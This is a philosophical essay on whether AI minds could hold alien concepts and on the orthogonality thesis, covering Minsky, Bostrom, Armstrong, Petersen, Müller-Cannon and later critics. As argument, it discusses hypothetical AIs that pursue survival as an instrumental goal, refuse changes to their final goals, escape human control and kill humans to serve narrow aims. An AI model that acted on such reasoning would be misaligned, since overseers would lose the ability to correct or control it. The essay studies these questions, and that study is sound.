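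### More distinctions than descriptions

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a counting argument to explore whether a language model might use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Each distinction divides the model's possible internal states into two groups, those that have some property and those that lack it. We can describe a property only with a finite string of symbols, and all such strings fit into a single numbered list. If the model has infinitely many possible states, Georg Cantor's theorem implies that the groups of states do not fit into any such list, so some distinctions must lack a finite description.

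A real computer has finitely many states, so Cantor's theorem does not apply to it directly. But N states still allow 2^N properties. Ten on/off switches, for example, have 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ properties. There aren't enough short descriptions for all of these, so some properties take at least 1,024 bits to specify, which is as long as a list marking each state "yes" or "no".

The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to ten coins on a table, so it does not show that a system has concepts beyond our grasp. Pierucci and colleagues grant that most of these divisions are arbitrary and should not count as representations. They leave open whether any trained model has a representation that we cannot put into human terms, which they say is a question for experiment.

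Their better reason for looking, which doesn't depend on infinity, is that methods for examining models tend to find what is already familiar, just as a survey conducted only in English would find mostly English speakers. Many methods begin with a human concept, such as truth or refusal, and search for something inside the model that corresponds to it. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers tend to judge its results by whether they can give them sensible names.

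### Minsky on arithmetic

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, argued that different minds would come to think alike in some respects, however many minds are possible. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) gives two reasons to think that we could talk to aliens who wanted to talk to us. The first is that all problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials, and need ways to represent objects, causes and goals to manage them. The second is that some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that almost every evolving intelligence will find them. He calls this *sparseness*, and his main example is arithmetic.

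The idea came partly from an experiment in which Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the simplest Turing machines, idealised computers that each follow a small table of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck in loops. Every one of the few that did anything interesting counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Any machine that counted in a slightly different way would be much more complicated, so Minsky expects a mind that searches through simple processes to find ordinary counting first.

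Minsky also tried to change arithmetic, without success. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 = 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once we have made everything else consistent, we have only renamed the old numbers. Or suppose we make 139 and 145 the same number. Their difference, 6, is then zero, so 4 + 5 = 3, and a sum can be smaller than either of its parts. Such numbers would be unreliable for counting. Minsky concludes that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated and arbitrary".

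That conclusion is too strong, because the second example, the arithmetic of a clock with six hours, is simple and has everyday uses. On an ordinary clock, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, and we count weekdays in the same way. Minsky calls such systems useless for keeping track of real things, but they work for hours, even though they don't work for counting sheep. A creature whose life depended on the tides might discover clock arithmetic early, but it would still have no simple alternative to ordinary counting for finding out how many eggs it had laid. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim, that there are few simple tools for any one job.

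The narrower form assumes that the creature has the job to do. One of Minsky's imaginary critics asks why aliens couldn't perceive whole scenes instead of separate things. Minsky replies that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a mind that didn't group them would never see the same thing twice and could never learn from experience. This is a good reason to expect some grouping, but the groups need not be countable objects. A being that drifted in the open sea might deal mainly with warmth, pressure and saltiness, which vary continuously, and it might not need whole numbers until much later.

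The evidence for convergence is also thin. The Maya developed arithmetic without contact with Europe or Asia, but they had human brains. Language models can do arithmetic too, having learned it from our textbooks. Minsky studied machines, but he listed them in the order of one particular notation, so his evidence also depends partly on the choice of reference machine. Counting is, however, short to write in any notation that people have found useful.

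Minsky asks which ideas a search would find first. This is a better question than how many minds are possible, because the answer gives some minds a higher probability than others, which a count of designs cannot do. He calls his arguments "very weak" and allows that they may hold only for the early stages of mental evolution, while beings are still concerned with survival and control of their surroundings. At later stages, he says, we might be unable to sympathise with what the aliens consider important, but we could still hope to understand how they keep track of space and time.

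## The orthogonality thesis: that intelligence and final goals can vary independently

Minsky expected very different minds to agree about arithmetic, but Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that minds need not want the same things, however intelligent they are. His *orthogonality thesis* is that, with few exceptions, an agent could in principle have any final goal, whatever its level of intelligence. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.

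Bostrom's examples are an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that wants to calculate digits of pi forever, and one that wants as many paperclips as possible. An alien would probably care about things like food, injury or offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky to show how easily people assume that other minds want what humans want. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently thought of her as attractive in herself, and did not consider whether a giant insect would be attracted to her.

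### Bostrom's definition and Hume's theory

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "something like instrumental rationality", including prediction and planning but not judging whether the ends are worth pursuing. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would book an agonising operation for next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday, although he would suffer as much as anyone when Tuesday came. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom does not take a position on that, but points out that the man might plan his week flawlessly, which would make him highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

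David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, and that some desire is always needed too. If he was right, an agent could learn any number of facts without acquiring a new final goal. This would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, the thesis could be true in any of three ways:

- An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever those beliefs move it to do.
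- An agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs of that kind.
- Someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

Bostrom does not show that any of these is actually the case, but they make the critic's task harder. A critic who argues that moral knowledge can motivate an agent, for example, must also argue that every sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire that knowledge and that it would always outweigh the agent's other motives.

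### Possibility, difficulty and correlation

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims:

- **Possibility:** for more or less any final goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that has it.
- **No extra difficulty:** such an agent is no harder to build than an equally able agent with a different goal, apart from any difficulty in the goal itself.
- **No correlation:** among the agents that people will in fact build, intelligence and final goals are unrelated.

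Bostrom's thesis is the possibility claim. He adds in a footnote that this does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article that Yudkowsky and others edited, calls the possibility claim the weak form of the thesis and the claim of no extra difficulty the strong form.

An essay that rejects the strong form, *The Obliqueness Thesis*, interprets it as a claim about the length of programs:

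length of the whole agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

If the code for intelligence takes a million bits and the description of a paperclip takes a thousand, the agent should take about 1,001,000 bits, plus a fixed amount for joining the two. According to the essay, however, some goals can reuse parts of the code for intelligence. An agent that thinks by finding analogies between mathematical structures, for instance, could have a goal about such structures with few extra bits. Some pairings of intelligence and goal would then be more natural than others, but the rest would still be possible.

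The possibility claim doesn't imply that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. Suppose people build 100 agents, 50 of them highly intelligent. If 45 of those 50 are friendly to humans but only 5 of the other 50 are, every combination exists, yet intelligence and friendliness have a correlation of 0.8. The claim of no extra difficulty doesn't imply a lack of correlation either. Purple paint is no harder to apply than white, but most ceilings are white because people choose white.

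Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, the fullest defence of the thesis, begins with evidence about people. Great scientists have been humanitarian (Darwin), vindictive (Newton) and amoral (the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun), which hints that high intelligence has little influence on ethics. These cases refute the idea that intelligence guarantees goodness, but they can't show that the two are uncorrelated. That would take a representative sample, and a sample of humans might not tell us much about machines.

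Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, concludes that real designers will probably aim at a narrow range of goals, so the thesis is mainly a warning to them that making a system intelligent won't make its goals good. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis similarly, as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also accepts that strange minds are possible, and disputes only which ones would survive competition.

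Bostrom thinks we may be able to predict what a superintelligent agent will pursue. We might know what goal its designers successfully gave it. If it began as a detailed simulation of a human brain, it might keep that person's motives. We can also expect it to pursue intermediate goals that help with almost any final goal, such as staying in existence. Bostrom adds that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than human values, which implies that simple goals are more likely to result when designers fail.

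### Armstrong's argument from ideal agents

Armstrong starts with agents that have unlimited resources and works down to machines that could exist:

1. Any goal whose achievement can be measured can be turned into a reward signal.
2. An ideal agent such as AIXI will pursue whatever reward signal it receives, with the greatest possible success.
3. An ideal agent with goal G could design a machine for our world that pursued G efficiently.
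4. Highly intelligent agents with goal G could therefore exist in our world.

The first two steps don't clearly distinguish a goal from its reward signal. An AIXI that received a reward for every paperclip would maximize the reward rather than the number of paperclips. Arbital's article concedes that AIXI's design suits only goals about its own sensory data, and that it would be hard to make such an agent aim to create diamonds in the outside world. Armstrong's other ideal agent avoids this problem. It is a supercomputer outside the universe that computes the future and advises an obedient agent inside the universe.

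The third step is the most doubtful. An ideal designer would find the best possible machine for pursuing G, but the best possible machine might not be very good. An infinitely skilled engineer could not make a perpetual-motion machine run either. Armstrong supports this step by listing what anyone who denies the thesis must accept. There must be some goal G for which all of the following are true:

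- A human society that badly wanted to design an efficient machine with goal G would fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
- A rich and highly motivated society could not achieve G by its own efforts.
- No kind of training or evolution could produce a highly intelligent agent that pursued G.

He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims". The second looks especially implausible for a goal like making paperclips, since people manage to do all sorts of odd things when they have a reason to. But the thesis is about final goals, and a society that made paperclips for money would have money, or what it buys, as its final goal.

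Armstrong answers by putting the worker and the employer into one machine. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. Armstrong imagines an AI with two parts. The first is an intelligent part whose only goal is to survive. The second is a simple part that measures progress towards the goal G and threatens to erase the first if progress is too slow. The AI as a whole pursues G with the full intelligence of its first part.

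Whether G is then the AI's *final* goal depends on what it takes to have a goal. Armstrong's informal test is whether an agent brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, making ice cream is one of its goals. The two-part AI passes this test, though someone who looked inside might say that one part works toward G out of fear and that neither part wants G.

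His argument about *oracles* does not rely on threats. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the oracle about its options and take the one that best served G, so the combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore claim that nobody could build an oracle. But every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions, so the critic has to explain why only agents with certain goals could have this ability, and why they would lose it if their goals changed.

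The argument assumes that the oracle has no final goals that interfere with its answers. A superintelligence that cared about people might lie to an AI that was planning to harm them. A critic could insist that all superintelligences would have such goals, but would have to explain why nobody could build the predicting part alone.

Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents we could build, not to have proved it. He thinks it is weakest for superintelligent AIs, because the process that produced them might be able to give them only some goals. But he finds it much less plausible that they would all end up with one of a small set of goals. Designers who suspected this would do everything they could to prevent it, and a critic of the thesis has to claim that they would always fail.

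### The paperclip argument, step by step

Yudkowsky's argument is more direct. Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would need to answer two factual questions: how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and which plans would produce many. A machine that could answer these questions could also follow a rule of carrying out the best plan it finds, and it would then make paperclips without being paid.

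Suppose, for example, that such a machine controls a workshop for a year and forecasts the results of three plans.

| Plan | Paperclips | Syringes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the present equipment all year | 12 million | 0 |
| Study metallurgy for three months, then run equipment that is three times as fast | 27 million | 0 |
| Convert the workshop to medical supplies | 0 | 5 million |

Given the same forecasts, a rule that selects the plan with the most paperclips picks the second plan, and one that selects the plan with the most syringes picks the third. Each stage of the argument depends on an assumption.

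To make forecasts, the machine must be able to work out the facts without deciding what is good. Hume observed that statements about what *is* seem different in kind from statements about what *ought* to be. The argument in Arbital's article relies only on the weaker point that we can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether we ought to go outside. This makes a goal different from a belief. A machine that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would get its forecasts wrong, but preferring paperclips to syringes need not cause any such errors.

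No machine can study everything, so it needs some way to rank questions. The article argues that the machine's goal supplies the ranking. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would study metallurgy because that leads to more paperclips, whether or not it finds metals interesting. If acting like a curious machine would produce more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent machine would know that too. This argument assumes that the machine can tell roughly which research will be useful. People often can't, and curiosity sometimes leads them to useful discoveries that they could not have planned.

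In this argument, a forecaster with a rule for action counts as an agent with a final goal. Some people would say that really wanting something takes more, perhaps feelings. Even if they are right, the machine would still make 27 million paperclips.

Even if an intelligent machine could rewrite itself, it might keep its goal. The article compares the machine to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would expect more people to die if he took it. Similarly, a machine that judges every change by the number of paperclips it would lead to will reject a change that makes it care about something else. This argument assumes that "paperclip" keeps a clear meaning as the machine learns more. One reader asks in the comments what the machine would do after learning that static electricity can hold papers together.

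*The Obliqueness Thesis* largely accepts the story of the aliens, but argues that it separates goals from intelligence less cleanly than it seems to. The offer changes our beliefs about what will get us what we want, and leaves our values alone. More intelligent people would come to different conclusions about which aliens were honest and what they would accept as a paperclip, so they would make different things. The essay predicts something similar for final goals, because an agent has to express them in terms of its picture of the world. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent's goal would stay exactly the same as its intelligence grew, but a weak reason to think that a highly intelligent paperclip-maker could not exist.

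The claim of no extra difficulty is less secure. Researchers can write down exact designs for agents with unlimited computing power, and each design leaves the goal open. But the article reports that, as of early 2017, the latest designs for agents that could reason about themselves needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. For a statement of size 10, that could mean 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or about 10³⁰⁸, steps. A critic of the thesis has to argue that engineers could make such designs practical for some goals but not others.

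Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took that possibility seriously in the comments. He noted that arguments about unlimited agents don't establish anything about efficiency. For example, the most useful methods of learning might work naturally only for goals about an agent's own inputs, and redirecting them towards the outside world might always use up some of the agent's resources. Yudkowsky was 99 per cent confident that a paperclip-maker could be about 95 per cent as efficient as any other agent. Christiano thought this was far too confident, and considered even 50 per cent efficiency no more than "very likely". He also thought the thesis was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, so its failure would not necessarily be good news.

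### Goals that do not fit

Armstrong says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and Bostrom also allows exceptions. A very simple system couldn't store a very complicated goal, and no agent could function well if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was.

Other goals concern the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wanted to be stupid might start out brilliant, but it would not remain so for long, and it is hard to see how it would have become brilliant while it had that goal. The same problem can arise indirectly if an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be less capable.

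Some goals also undermine themselves. Nobody can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. An agent can still have an impossible goal. Armstrong's example is trying to disprove a basic rule of logic, which would lead an intelligent agent to look for a contradiction in logic itself. Circular preferences are more damaging. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a pound for each swap it prefers. A trader can swap the agent's tea for cocoa, the cocoa for coffee, and the coffee for tea, leaving it with the drink it started with and three pounds less.

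A commenter on Arbital's article objects that defenders of the thesis can exclude any goal that would be a counterexample. If "any goal" comes to mean any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis is true by definition and uninformative. Armstrong avoids this by stating in advance that he excludes goals that are too complex to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Circular preferences should probably be excluded too, but none of these restrictions rules out counting sand or making paperclips.

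### Whether intelligence includes judging ends

If intelligence is skill at choosing means, the possibility claim nearly follows from the definition, which doesn't restrict the ends. It doesn't strictly follow, because efficient machines might turn out to be possible for only some goals. If intelligence includes judging ends well, the thesis is much more controversial. It would imply that an agent could be an excellent judge of what is worth pursuing and still devote itself to paperclips. Anyone who thinks good judgement would rule this out should conclude that the thesis is false on this definition.

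*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defines intelligence as the ability to pursue a goal and wisdom as the ability to judge whether to pursue it. It cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as a reason to think that wisdom is not just more intelligence, since "if intelligence implied wisdom, orthogonality would be false." But Bostrom had already defined intelligence in a way that excludes wisdom. A critic who thinks that real intelligence includes wisdom can accept the quoted sentence and reject orthogonality.

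Wording also affects how plausible the thesis seems. Armstrong observes that "all rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds reasonable, while "all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous, although both might describe the same machines. Arbital's article argues that the word "intelligent" does not matter in practice, because a machine that can enclose a star to collect its energy is just as powerful if we refuse to call it intelligent. That is correct about the danger, but it leaves open what intelligence is.

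Defenders of the narrow definition might call the broader one anthropocentric. That is fair if the broader definition requires an agent to have ends that humans find sensible, for example by ruling out an intelligent paperclip-maker because paperclips are dull. It is not fair if the definition requires only that an agent can examine its ends and revise them for good reasons, because an alien could do that and reach conclusions that we would not. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. He may have been wrong, but his argument was about agents of any species.

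The narrow definition also has a history in human theory. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that classical decision theory assumes an agent's knowledge is independent of its values. It argues that intelligence in living things is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This applies to bees as much as to people, so it does not make humans the standard. It also does not refute the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A bee learns about flowers because it needs nectar, but a machine with no use for nectar might learn about them too if that helped it make paperclips.

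## Objections to the orthogonality thesis

Critics and defenders of the orthogonality thesis do not always have the same claim in mind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes defenders for arguing that a highly intelligent agent with hostile goals is possible and then writing as if intelligence and motivation had almost no connection. According to the essay, this makes hostile AI seem more likely than the argument shows. An objection can therefore refute the claim that intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated in the systems people build without refuting Bostrom's own claim about what is possible.

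### Moral truths that move whoever knows them

One objection, if it worked, would refute even the possibility claim:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has a motive to do it.
4. Every sufficiently intelligent agent would therefore have a motive to act morally, whatever goal it started with.

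The first premise, *moral realism*, and the third, *moral internalism*, each have substantial support among specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true), but probably few specialists accept both. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, and 45 per cent favoured its opposite. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both, but Dung thinks the real figure is lower because realists are more likely to reject internalism.

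Supporters of the second premise can compare moral truths to mathematical ones. A machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would know that there are no married bachelors, although nobody discovers such truths by looking. Supporters can ask why moral truths should be harder to discover. One difference is that false beliefs in mathematics tend to lead to contradictions, whereas a false moral view can apparently be consistent throughout. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. Because this Caligula's views are already consistent, they contain no inconsistencies that more intelligence could help him remove.

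A realist can answer that we see some moral truths on reflection, rather than finding them all by removing contradictions. For instance, we see that Parfit's man is wrong to ignore future agony just because it will fall on a Tuesday. That may be true, but the second premise then requires every highly intelligent agent to have this kind of insight, and skill at planning is no evidence of it. Saying that a superintelligence would be fully rational doesn't help either. If "rational" means responding correctly to moral reasons, this assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

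Dung accepts the third premise for the sake of argument but denies that it makes us safe. Psychopaths may be real examples of *amoralists*, people who can say correctly what morality requires but feel no inclination to do it. Internalists usually grant that a professor of ethics could be like this, and deny only that he would be making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses moral words without fully meaning them. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

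I think this reply shows that "discover" has two meanings. If discovering moral truths only requires answering moral questions correctly, a superintelligence would presumably be able to do it, but the third premise would not apply. The third premise does apply if discovery requires sincere moral judgement, including the motive to act on it, but then the second premise assumes that every sufficiently intelligent agent has moral motives. A critic could insist that an agent without these motives lacks some knowledge and so is not fully intelligent. This again relies on the broad definition of intelligence, and an agent without that knowledge could still make paperclips just as quickly.

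Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal, or that other motives can outweigh the moral one. A machine need not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might be stronger than its moral motive.

The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more cautious claim, which counts only against the view that intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated. He suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its general problem-solving ability.

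Dung replies that a machine could understand morality very well, and write the best papers on ethics, without caring about morality. This answers anyone who infers good motives from good moral reasoning, but it doesn't fully answer Railton, whose hypothesis could be true of motives as well as understanding. However, the evidence about psychopaths comes from people, who learn about both the world and right and wrong from the same parents during childhood, while a machine could learn the two separately or learn only one.

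### How a machine might learn a complicated goal

Petersen argues, without relying on moral realism, that a machine would have to *learn* any complicated final goal, and that learning it would tend to make the machine ethical. He too disputes a claim about which agents are likely, and he allows that there could be exceptions.

Even the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is ambiguous. It does not specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, which could never hold paper, or ordinary clips in a world where the machine has used up all the paper. A programmer could settle some of these questions in advance, but the machine would have to settle the rest.

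Petersen sees a dilemma here, which he traces to Hume. If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard was already its real final goal. If it has no further standard, the correction is arbitrary, and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes that the machine correct its goal by *coherence*, adjusting its beliefs and its goal until they fit together and treating none of them as beyond revision. He thinks coherence is a standard, but too formal to count as a goal.

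He then extends coherence from one moment to a whole life, and from one agent to many. The philosopher Sharon Street describes a woman called Hortense who, like Parfit's man, does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day arrives she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she hires thugs to carry her to the hospital. Someone whose present and future selves work against each other like this hardly counts as one agent.

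Software complicates this, because engineers can copy and divide it. A machine may find no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor that carries on its goals. Petersen argues that it should then see itself as a successor too, with its human designers as predecessors. It should therefore interpret its goal by what they wanted, which was paperclips that people could use. There is also no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's. A machine that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very like ethics.

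The argument is least convincing when it moves from successors back to designers. A machine that wants paperclips has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will be making the paperclips later. It has no such reason to care what its designers wanted, unless it already aims to do what they intended. People know that natural selection gave them many of their desires because those desires led to more descendants, yet they use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood their purpose.

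Petersen puts the probability that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, partly because several of his claims have to be true together. Five independent claims with a probability of 80 per cent each have only about a one-in-three chance of all being true. He also concedes that a machine would not need to learn a simple goal. Someone might specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy, shape and range of sizes. If a machine could become superintelligent with that goal, his argument would give no reason to expect it to be ethical.

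### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis when "intelligence" means skill at choosing means. They object to how people use it in the case for *existential risk* from AI, the risk that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. They reconstruct that case in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
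2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk for humanity.

One of them posted a summary online, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, and invited criticism. According to the summary, the first premise is about general intelligence, which covers every mental ability that humans have, and the second is about instrumental intelligence. An argument does not establish its conclusion if a word changes meaning between premises. For example, "feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, so feathers cannot be dark" fails because "light" refers first to weight and then to colour.

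Müller and Cannon doubt that either meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises true. A machine with general intelligence could think about ethics and reconsider its goals, so they reject the second premise in that sense. They also think that merely instrumental intelligence would not create an existential risk. Their example is a superintelligent machine that wants to win at Go. People who believe in the risk expect the machine to realise that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that killing all humans is bad, or that some things matter more than Go.

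Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine can consider a statement without having to accept it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would make it less likely to believe so. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad if the number of wins stays the same. Häggström recognises that this assumes there is no objective sense of "bad" for the machine to discover. But even if there is one, the machine might accept that killing is objectively bad and not care, as several readers of the online summary pointed out.

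Häggström agrees with the argument about Gandhi's pill that a machine would usually refuse to change its final goal, because it would judge the change by the goal it already has, but he thinks there are exceptions. He imagines a more powerful machine that can read a paperclip-maker's code and gives it an ultimatum. If the paperclip-maker refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the stronger machine will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip-maker calculates that agreeing will result in more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal, which is an intelligent choice by the standard of the goal it had.

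One reader offered AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, as an example of a machine with wide-ranging intelligence whose goal never changes. Another objected that AIXI isn't a counterexample because it can't reason about its goals. That is correct, but people who worry about AI have exactly this kind of machine in mind, one that pursues a goal with great skill and never questions it.

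The simplest repair is to use the instrumental sense of intelligence in both premises. To escape human control, a machine would need to be good at planning, engineering and persuasion. Dung notes that superiority in some strategically important fields might be enough, even without superintelligence. Müller and Cannon could reject the repaired argument only by showing that no machine can become that good at these things without also revising its goals for the better. Their objection would then depend on a substantial claim about how minds work, rather than on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence".

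### Whether the goal can stay fixed while the mind grows

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip-making machine could not realise that ecosystems matter more and change its goal accordingly. Häggström answered that the machine's goal would then have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up, rather than simply to maximise paperclips. This follows from what he means by a final goal, but if we redescribe every change of goal in this way, no observation could count against the stability of final goals. His answer also leaves open whether capable minds have fixed goals of this kind at all.

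In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops, and that the usual argument against this rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are. This is an objection to the claim that an AI's final goal will not change. An agent that revises its goals still has some goal at every stage, and Totschnig's argument does not show that the later goals must be good.

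People seem to revise their final goals. Petersen mentions Scrooge, who comes to value warm company over money, though we could say either that he changed his final goal or that he found a better way to be happy. Dung offers two reasons why a machine might differ from us. The first is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as hunger and the need for air, which we don't revise. I find this unconvincing, since some people starve themselves for a cause. The second is that training may fix a machine's goals by a process independent of its reasoning, which may not be true of humans.

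Revision also need not lead different agents to the same goals. One reader of the online summary imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent. Each might think longer about politics, drop some inconsistent opinions and still love the same country, because that attachment came from history, not argument. Anyone who thinks both would give up nationalism at some level of intelligence has to explain why.

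Jessica Taylor takes a middle position in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), that some of an agent's values change with its beliefs about the world and others do not. For example, students who learn from quantum mechanics that matter is nothing like they had supposed still like the same music, but someone who stops believing in a creator may reorganise their whole life. Taylor's view seems to describe humans more accurately than complete independence does. It counts against the claims of no extra difficulty and no correlation, but not against the possibility claim.

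Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, goes further and denies that we can describe intelligence separately from motives. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), she listed five fallacies about AI, the fifth being that we can characterise intelligence "purely", without considering the limitations, biases, strategies or goals of any particular kind of agent. Human infants learn so much partly because they are curious, watch where other people look, and want to cooperate and imitate. Mitchell thinks it would be hasty to dismiss these traits as human quirks, because any generally intelligent system might need something like them.

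Her point applies mainly to the claim of no extra difficulty. Defenders of that claim reply that a paperclip-maker doesn't need curiosity as a separate drive if it can tell which knowledge leads to paperclips. But present training methods start with systems that can't yet tell this.

When engineers train a program with rewards, it becomes competent much more easily with some goals than with others. An example is the computer game Minecraft, in which players gather materials and build tools. A program rewarded only for finishing the game almost never finishes by luck, so it has nothing to learn from. Engineers get a more competent player if they also reward it for exploring and collecting new materials, even though finishing the game is the only goal they care about.

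That is evidence about one way of building agents. The strong form of the thesis, as Arbital words it, is about whether an agent can exist that pursues a given goal with no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Someone who understood intelligence thoroughly might program a good Minecraft player directly, without giving it a love of exploring. Nobody knows how to do this, so the strong form could be true and still be a poor guide to the systems that companies will train.

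Dung thinks critics would have to show that certain abilities *require* certain final goals. He finds some evidence against such a requirement in *reinforcement learning*, which trains systems with rewards. Researchers can train systems to score very well on almost any reward signal, as long as the rewards are not too rare. Programs that play video games have even become very skilled at something pointless, moving in circles forever, because a flaw in the scoring rewarded it.

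Dung accepts that it is an open question whether such a variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. He also treats the reward as roughly the system's final goal, which leaves a further gap in the evidence, because a reward can shape a system without becoming its goal. For example, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but we ended up wanting sugar, friends and music.

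### Which agents would survive competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, accepts the possibility claim but disputes that a self-improving machine would keep a narrow goal it happened to pick up in training. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, the essay predicts that competition will favour agents that value intelligence itself, along with keeping options open and understanding more of the world.

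According to the essay, a paperclip-maker has the extra work of keeping its idea of a paperclip clear as its understanding of physics changes, resisting self-improvements that would weaken its attachment to paperclips, and defending its future against rivals that want only to become more capable. Even a slight handicap could matter over a long period. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, but the paperclip-maker's grow by 9.9 per cent a year and the other's by 10 per cent. The other agent would have about 2.5 times as many resources after 1,000 years and nearly 9,000 times as many after 10,000 years.

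But the handicap compounds like this only if it takes a constant share of the agent's resources. A paperclip-maker could delay making paperclips and devote all its resources to growth until it had no rivals. Remembering what a paperclip is might then take about the same amount of resources however large the agent became, and so a shrinking share of the total. The essay admits that a paperclip-maker could do science and gather computing power "for now", but answers that selection also tests whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection and surprise. That may be true, but the objection still needs an argument that valuing intelligence for its own sake holds up better.

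The essay also calls it contradictory that a machine could be reflective enough to conquer the world yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the machine could notice this and still not care. Parents who learn that natural selection explains their love for their children do not usually love them less.

Competition might also end early if a machine with a narrow goal gained control of everything before more adaptable rivals appeared. The essay treats this as the most serious difficulty for its view. It replies that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate unfamiliar threats, and that greater intelligence would help with all three. That is true, but the winner could become more intelligent in order to make paperclips. If it did so slightly less efficiently than a rival would have, there would be no rival left to replace it.

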